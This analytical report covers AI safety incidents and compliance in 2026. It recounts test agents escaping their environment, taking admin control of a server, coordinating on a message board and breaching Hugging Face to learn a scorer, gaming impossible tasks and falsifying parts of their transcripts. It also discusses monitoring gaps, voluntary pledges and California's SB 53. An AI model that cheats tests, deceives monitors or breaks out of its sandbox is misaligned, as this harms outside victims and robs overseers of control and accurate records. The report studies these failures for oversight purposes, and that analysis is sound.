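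On 27 June a security monitor flagged suspicious activity on the internal network. Staff traced it to a hacking test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the known weaknesses, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

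By the next day, agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, obtained some of its credentials and internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

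Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI to investigate its own systems and begin stopping the tests, and on 20 July it connected the tests with the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, nearly eight weeks after a team first saw the warning signs and three weeks after staff decided to let a test continue.

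The design of the test contributed to the incident. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the expected answers. They then wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

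OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by cheating. This would have made the results less reliable even if no agent had broken out, since some passes might have reflected skill at finding answers rather than at the assigned hacking task. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it found were small-scale experiments, but they matter for any safeguard that relies on an accurate record of what a model did.

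### Alarms that nobody acted on

Previously unknown software flaws let the agents get out but don't explain why they had so much time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and the company's own chronology supports this. In June the responders diagnosed the problem correctly but let the test run. In July they repaired the server, the normal response to a security fault, but restarted the tests without having established why agents were cooperating to break the rules. Repairing a server offers limited protection if the agents are still looking for another way out.

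OpenAI was already monitoring the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning, in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it did not run those monitors on these tests. It also did not apply the instructions and automatic reviews that restrain the models it sells. Measuring a model's full ability requires removing some protections, but a monitor that only raises an alarm needn't reduce that ability.

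OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitor would do in the next incident, because OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour using what it learned from investigating this incident, then applied it to the same events. The result is a useful check that the monitor can recognise a known failure, but weaker evidence that it would recognise an unfamiliar one.

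An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test after the June alarm. If a monitor catches 90% of dangerous episodes and staff stop the test in half of those cases, the safeguard stops 45% of dangerous episodes. Raising detection to 99% would increase that to only 49.5%, while it would rise to 90% if staff acted on every alarm.

The most promising fix may be to make staff justify continuing an activity rather than stopping it. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff have 30 minutes to establish that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. In June the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rules, staff who are unsure should stop it, though this will become less effective if false alarms are so common that staff start dismissing alerts quickly.

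Some other escapes in 2026 needed less ingenuity. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. A developer can guard against such errors by checking its settings before every test and having someone else check them again. Software flaws like those in the July case call for several independent barriers, because a developer can't list flaws that nobody has discovered.

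### Tests that changed a decision

Test results also led OpenAI to slow or stop several projects in 2026. In early August, internal tests of its next model, Astra, showed large gains in hacking ability. On 7 August, the company said it "cannot rule out" a critical level of cyber capability under its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as the framework required.

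OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that further tests had placed the model at the critical level, making it the first OpenAI model to be rated critical. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to release it to paying customers within days, but it restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The test results led to about four weeks of tighter precautions and a public version with less dangerous capability than the underlying model, but they did not prevent the release.

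It is hard to tell how much of this the tests alone achieved, because OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face incident at the same time and gave both as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. In August OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work continued, and that the new controls added an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. These measures went further than a developer would need to go if it only wanted to appear careful. But the pause was a response to harm from a break-in, whereas the Astra tests led to precautions before that model reached the public.

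Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework that same month, as its models approached or reached the critical levels. Experience with real models may well justify changing a document whose main ideas date from 2023. But a company can also revise a threshold it is about to cross, so a test result affects its decisions only as long as it keeps the rule that connects them.

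OpenAI paused training again after the September escape. This time it used teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments before restarting. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. It said it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out harder routes, and the agents in July were notably persistent.

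These findings can be read for or against the pauses. OpenAI had spent time in August hardening and attacking its research environments, yet serious weaknesses remained a month later. But the second pause exposed weaknesses before another group of agents could use them, which is the purpose of such a test. Outside checks also give some reason for caution. METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in 2026 had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

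GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a safety test stopping a launch. OpenAI dropped the planned October release, then weeks away, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No new public disaster had prompted the decision. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

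Whether the delay reduced risk depends on what changed between the two models. If OpenAI removed the tendency to exceed instructions, the test worked as intended. If it adjusted the model until it passed one particular test, the tendency might reappear in situations the test doesn't cover.

OpenAI modelled a test on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and may go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July incident, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement in a relevant behaviour, but OpenAI wrote the test and was training its models against the behaviours behind the incident, so the result is less informative about failures that nobody has yet seen.

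A model that never fails in testing can also have a failure rate high enough to matter at scale. If it passes 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and a single agent set up the main message board that hundreds of others then joined. If only one agent in 10,000 would take such a step and a developer runs 20,000 of them independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. A test of agents working alone can therefore measure each agent's behavior accurately and still miss the danger from the group.

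### The tests that nobody counts

The public knows about these events largely because companies chose to describe them, and companies also chose what outsiders could examine. OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warnings in May and the later attack on its own systems. METR's agreement also excluded OpenAI's response and planned repairs. OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms of the work, although METR said no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It stood by its findings but acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its editing.

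METR therefore has strong evidence of what the agents did but little evidence of why the company failed to stop them. The account of missed warnings, which matters most for judging fidelity, comes almost entirely from OpenAI. It is unflattering to the company, which is some reason to believe it, but nobody outside has checked whether it is complete. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what a fuller inquiry would cover, including which training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR thinks such an inquiry could take weeks or months, whereas its investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises.

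Incidents are also more likely to come to light when they harm somebody who notices. Hugging Face detected an intruder and disclosed this publicly. OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity and, as a result, notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. Some of those organisations may not have known that anything had happened. An agent that breaks a rule inside a developer's own network without causing an outage is even less likely to appear in any public record.

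Successes are harder to see because they often produce no public event. A monitor that stops an agent early leaves only a log entry, and when a team retrains an unannounced model because of a poor test result, there is no cancelled launch to report. Public incident records therefore omit many failures and probably even more successes, and outsiders cannot tell which omission distorts the picture more.

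No developer publishes how many tests passed without trouble, which is the number that would help most. Five known escapes in 50 rounds of testing would be an alarming rate of 10%, but five in 5,000 would be a much less alarming 0.1%. Even for the July tests, the public figure of "tens of thousands" of agents is too vague to calculate a rate, since the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents but only 0.8% of 90,000. Laws that require reports of serious incidents will improve the count of failures, but to calculate a failure rate, developers would also have to report how many tests they ran, under which safeguards, and how often someone stopped a test because of an alarm.

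## Whether companies kept their voluntary safety promises

Outsiders know little about how many safety tests developers run, but they know what developers have promised. Several groups have listed these promises, looked for evidence that each company kept them, and scored the results. The scores bear on the compliance part of the decomposition, though they mostly reflect what companies choose to publish about their compliance.

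### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They agreed to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House created no system to monitor whether they kept these commitments.

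*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The commitments don't define what would count as keeping them, so the researchers divided the text into 30 indicators, such as having a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own blog posts, technical reports and policies, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company earned one point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest.

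The companies' average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. The two extra months can't explain much of that difference, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies would have earned part of their higher score without signing.

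### What one point means

Anthropic earned 24 of the 30 points and Apple earned four.

| Commitment | Anthropic | Apple | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 23% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 92% |
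| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 35% |
| All indicators | 24 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 53% |

Anthropic earned a point on model-weight security for describing its protective measures, including controls that require two people to act together. It earned another because its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, indicated that it had an insider-risk programme. It missed the third because the policy discussed tools for managing access but didn't specifically say that they limited access to the weights. A point can therefore depend on one sentence in a policy and doesn't show how well the programme works.

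Anthropic got four of its points by default, because it made no models that generate sound or images and the researchers gave it full credit for marking such content. Without those four indicators it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%. Similar default points helped make marking such content the best-kept commitment, but the eight companies that did make such models still averaged 83.9%, higher than the average for any other commitment. The exception was Apple, which had said it intended to label AI-generated images but gave no evidence of having done so. It had signed only five months before the cut-off.

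Companies did worst at keeping their commitment to secure model weights. The paper gives their average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, a data-analysis company, which the paper lists among the companies with no points for this commitment but gives all three points in the detailed table. With only 16 companies and three indicators, one company's score can move the average by six percentage points.

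### From a score to a compliance rate

The 53% average reflects only what companies documented publicly, so they may have kept more of their promises than it suggests. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in private and score zero on them. A company that did 80% of what it promised and documented two-thirds of that would score about 53%, the same as one that did 53% and documented all of it.

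This problem is probably worst for the security of model weights, because describing the protections in detail could help a thief. Low scores may therefore reflect secrecy more than neglect. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could weaken security but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that others could disclose more.

Scores can also be too high. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, because phrases like "protecting children" were too vague for a stricter test.

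The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A July signatory whose models trailed the frontier could argue that the commitments never applied to its models. The study scored every company on its flagship model, so a low score doesn't prove that the company broke the commitments it signed.

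The scores also depend on how the commitments are weighted. Seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting and two cover rewards for reporting flaws, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. If each commitment counted equally, the average would fall to 49% and Microsoft would overtake Google.

These averages weight all companies equally, regardless of risk, so Adobe counts as much as OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier model safety, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. If the six accounted for 90% of the relevant risk, a risk-weighted average would be about 71%. Nobody knows their true share, but the headline average probably understates documented compliance among the companies that account for most of the risk.

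### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

A promise to publish something is easier to check. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven included xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai).

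The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers seven of the 16 signatories. Five had published frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), but Mistral and Z.ai still had not, more than a year after the deadline. Because the signatories had promised to publish, the lack of a public framework is itself a breach. The companies covered aren't a fair sample of all 16 signatories, since the index concentrates on the most capable developers.

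It is also unclear how much the Seoul promise achieved. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, before the summit. Meta published its framework and xAI published a draft in February 2025, the month of the deadline, so the promise may have influenced them more. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which the index also rates, did not sign and have no frameworks, but two companies are too few for a useful comparison.

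All five companies have kept their promise to publish a framework, but the frameworks vary widely in quality. The index's reviewers gave Anthropic's a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. Few of the frameworks set numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what test result would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group, and the reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. If a framework can't affect a release, publishing it is close to formal compliance alone.

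### Ratings by an expert panel

The July 2026 index is the fourth edition of a rating by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a questionnaire, which five companies returned, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its grades in the six areas, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

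| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

These grades measure companies against the reviewers' idea of good practice, which goes well beyond what the companies promised. For example, one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. A company that never agreed to such a ban breaks no promise by not signing. A low grade may mean that a company promised too little, while a low score in the White House study means that it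 did not document keeping its promises.

The choice of areas also affects the ranking. Z.ai ranks above xAI overall, although xAI has better grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks. The two have the same letter grade in the three areas that the table omits. Z.ai ranks higher because it did better on current harms, where reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of minors. Someone interested only in catastrophic risk could reasonably rank xAI higher.

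The panel can consider details that a yes-or-no score would leave out, such as whether an independent test came too late. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of one model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, which left the risks of that early use largely unassessed. But the institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

OpenAI scored highest on risk assessment for its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. The index came out in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI had not yet disclosed the earlier warning signs, so the reviewers could not have known about them. They may have fairly judged which tests OpenAI ran, but their grade showed little about whether the company could run them safely. In the decomposition's terms, ratings of this kind measure documented compliance and are weak evidence of fidelity.

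### Promises that companies rewrote

The text of the 2023 White House commitments is fixed, but a company can rewrite its own safety framework and then comply fully with a weaker promise. Suppose a promise would cut a risk by 50% if fully kept, but the company's compliance is only 60%, so the actual cut is 30%. If the company replaces it with a promise that would cut the risk by only 20% and fully keeps that one, its compliance score rises to 100% while the actual cut falls to 20%.

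The most disputed revision is the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February. The original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

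Anthropic argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a developer that stops alone may fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the new policy turns some former requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for protecting model weights. It adds that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The new policy also provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The index's reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine companies.

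In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky defends the change in a personal capacity. He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause.

Critics reply that Anthropic's staff encouraged that impression. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. The commenter had been asking about an apparently broken promise not to advance the frontier, and almost all of the employees answered that the scaling policy, unlike that promise, was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold Anthropic to. Zvi Mowshowitz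 writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned commitments including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

Karnofsky is right that the policy's text allowed for revision, so Anthropic did not necessarily breach the policy by withdrawing the pledge. But the critics' objection doesn't depend on a breach. The pledge may have led people to trust Anthropic more, or press less hard for regulation, because they thought it would stop when its safeguards fell behind. If so, Anthropic showed that their confidence was unwarranted when it withdrew the pledge.

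Whether the change increased risk depends mainly on whether Anthropic would have honoured the old pledge, which is unlikely to be known now that the pledge has been withdrawn. If a pause would have cut risk by 50%, but competition left only a one-in-ten chance of it happening, the pledge cut expected risk by about 5%, and a modest promise that the company will keep could cut it by more. A lone pause might also add risk by leaving less careful developers in the lead. But if Anthropic would have paused, and rivals or governments would have slowed down in response, the loss from withdrawing the pledge is large.

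Other developers have made similar changes. The index's reviewers found that OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments from earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement.

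Conditional promises are also nearly impossible to break. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped together under verifiable terms. If one major rival refuses, either company can keep training without contradicting its position. Compliance raters should therefore compare each company's conduct with its earlier promises as well as its current ones, and record whether the conditions for acting have ever been met. California's disclosure rule for revised frameworks should make that comparison easier.

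### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of voluntary promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

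Under the one-page accord, each company should set up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator should then assess them, and a committee of independent board members should oversee the process. The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts it with a June order that set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release.

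The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by including outside audits. But according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which quotes much of the text, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Neither IANS nor Hindustan Times mentions any duty to publish the findings or send them to the government. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be specific, suited to each company's role and open to public verification. The accord, however, applies the same terms to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as to companies whose main AI products are frontier models.

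The companies made their promises more specific at a White House meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to do three things by 31 December: form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting their controls into practice. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but said only that they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. A company could therefore miss the review deadline without clearly breaking its promise.

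Outsiders could easily tell if a company failed to make a promised announcement. They could also learn whether it had hired an auditor if it named the firm, but to judge the audit they would need to know what the auditor could examine and whether the company could end the contract after a critical report. A company that didn't publish its minimum standards could set them very low without outsiders noticing.

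An incident with an outside victim, like the one at Hugging Face, would show that a company's controls had failed. It would not prove that the company had broken its promise, because a company can audit its controls in good faith and still suffer a failure. Proof would more likely come from a leaked audit report, an employee who spoke out or an auditor who resigned publicly. Without one of these, outsiders could not tell whether a company had fixed the problems its auditor found or ignored them.

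## California's frontier AI law in its first year

SB 53 turned part of this voluntary system into law. A large developer still writes its own safety framework, but since 1 January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. In the law's first year, a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, a state official said the break-in at Hugging Face did not have to be reported, and the Attorney General sued OpenAI on other legal grounds.

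### How the law is meant to work

SB 53 applies to a company once it trains, or starts to train, a model above the 10²⁶-operation threshold. The company must publish a transparency report with each new model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents. Companies above the $500 million revenue threshold count as "large frontier developers" and have further duties.

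A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. Its transparency reports must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under the framework, give the results and describe the role of outside evaluators. Anyone can therefore compare what the company promised with what it reports having done.

A developer usually has 15 days to report an incident, but must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the state's reporting form includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

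If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to. This could matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI connected its tests with the intrusion on 20 July, so any report would have been due by 4 August. On 26 August, METR published its finding that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, and OpenAI would have had no duty to add this to its report.

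The public can also report incidents through the same portal as developers, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* by Cal OES, California's emergency office. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

The law also protects whistleblowers, but only if they are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who looked after OpenAI's software server and noticed agents using it as a message board might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still apply.

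A large developer risks a civil penalty under the act if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or departs from its own framework. The act doesn't require the Attorney General or the emergency office to inspect developers. In practice they depend on what developers file, what employees disclose and what outsiders notice in the published documents.

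Federal rules could one day replace the state reporting duty. The emergency office may designate a federal standard that is at least as strict, and a developer that chooses to follow it is then treated as meeting the state requirement. This would remove duplicate paperwork, but the state could still punish such a developer for breaking the federal standard, because doing so also violates SB 53.

### Two complaints about OpenAI's promises

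The first public dispute came five weeks after the law took effect. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. For models with that rating, the framework called for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

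OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

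OpenAI's defence fails if either its reading of the framework or its assessment of the model is wrong. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, read the documents and found no ambiguity. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and it assessed the model using substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

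So even on OpenAI's reading, whether it had complied depended on OpenAI's own judgement of its model, based on tests it considered incomplete. An outsider could disagree but would have trouble proving OpenAI wrong.

The law would discourage vague promises if courts interpreted them against the company, as they often interpret unclear contract terms against the party that drafted them. SB 53 contains no such rule, and a court might hesitate to penalize a company for breaking an unclear promise. The usual reason is that people deserve fair notice of what the law requires, but that concern is weaker here because OpenAI wrote the text.

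A second difficulty is that a company can call a material change to its framework a clarification in a safety report, then argue that it doesn't owe the published justification SB 53 requires for such changes. The distinction is easy to apply when a company corrects a typing error, but much harder when a new reading of the framework removes a safeguard from the model it is about to sell.

The September complaint is simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the law's requirements. It committed OpenAI to assessing each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assigning a risk tier from one to three in each category. Each tier has its own safeguards. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published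 no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It told Fortune that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, while the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI had assessed these models, and given Astra its "critical" cyber rating, under the older framework.

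This answer works better for some categories than others. Readers can find out how dangerous Astra is as a hacking tool without a tier number. But the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had made most pressing. OpenAI published some relevant results, such as its test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target, but without a tier, nobody outside the company can tell which safeguards it had promised for a model with those results.

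OpenAI could have broken the law in two ways. If it never made the assessments, it did not follow its framework, and if it made them but kept them private, it may have failed to publish the summaries the law requires at release. OpenAI's best defence is that the new framework only describes existing practice and sets up no separate procedure. That is hard to reconcile with a promise to assess each model and assign it a tier, but no authority has ruled on this.

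The September complaint would be much easier for the state to prove than the February one, which would require an investigator to judge how autonomous a model was. A lawyer could check the September complaint in an afternoon by comparing the framework with three sets of published documents, and would then need to ask OpenAI only whether unpublished assessments exist. A company has little excuse for leaving out its own tiers when, as the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

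The complaints also show that the law's publication requirement is working. A small non-profit could make both accusations because OpenAI had to publish its promises. The Attorney General will decide what happens next, and the office told Fortune in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

SB 53 recognises four categories of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, point out that the first three require actual harm.

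| Category | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | Not met: no known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Not met: damage far below the level of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
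| Deception of the developer by a frontier model, under further conditions | Disputed |

The incident closely fits the first half of the category in the third row. Hundreds of agents left their test environment and attacked another company for more than two days. If the category required only "loss of control", OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the incident.

The fourth category requires no injury, but all its conditions must hold at once. The first is that a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met this condition by getting round OpenAI's restrictions and trying to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide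 their actions.

METR's later finding about falsified transcripts supplied some of the missing evidence. A model that falsifies the record of its own actions deceives whoever relies on that record. This weakens monitoring even if the falsifications were small experiments, as METR found. The escape is weaker evidence because exploiting a server flaw is not deception in the ordinary sense. Because of the falsified transcripts, this condition looks more clearly met now than it did in July.

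The second condition is that the deception happens "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This excludes only tests that try to provoke deception, such as one in which researchers tempt a model to lie to its supervisors. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack assigned targets in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that this condition was arguably met. Press accounts described the exclusion more broadly. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

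The last and hardest condition is that the deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that a break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries meets this condition, since it is far less harmful than one that kills 50 people or costs $1 billion. They add that autonomous hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability.

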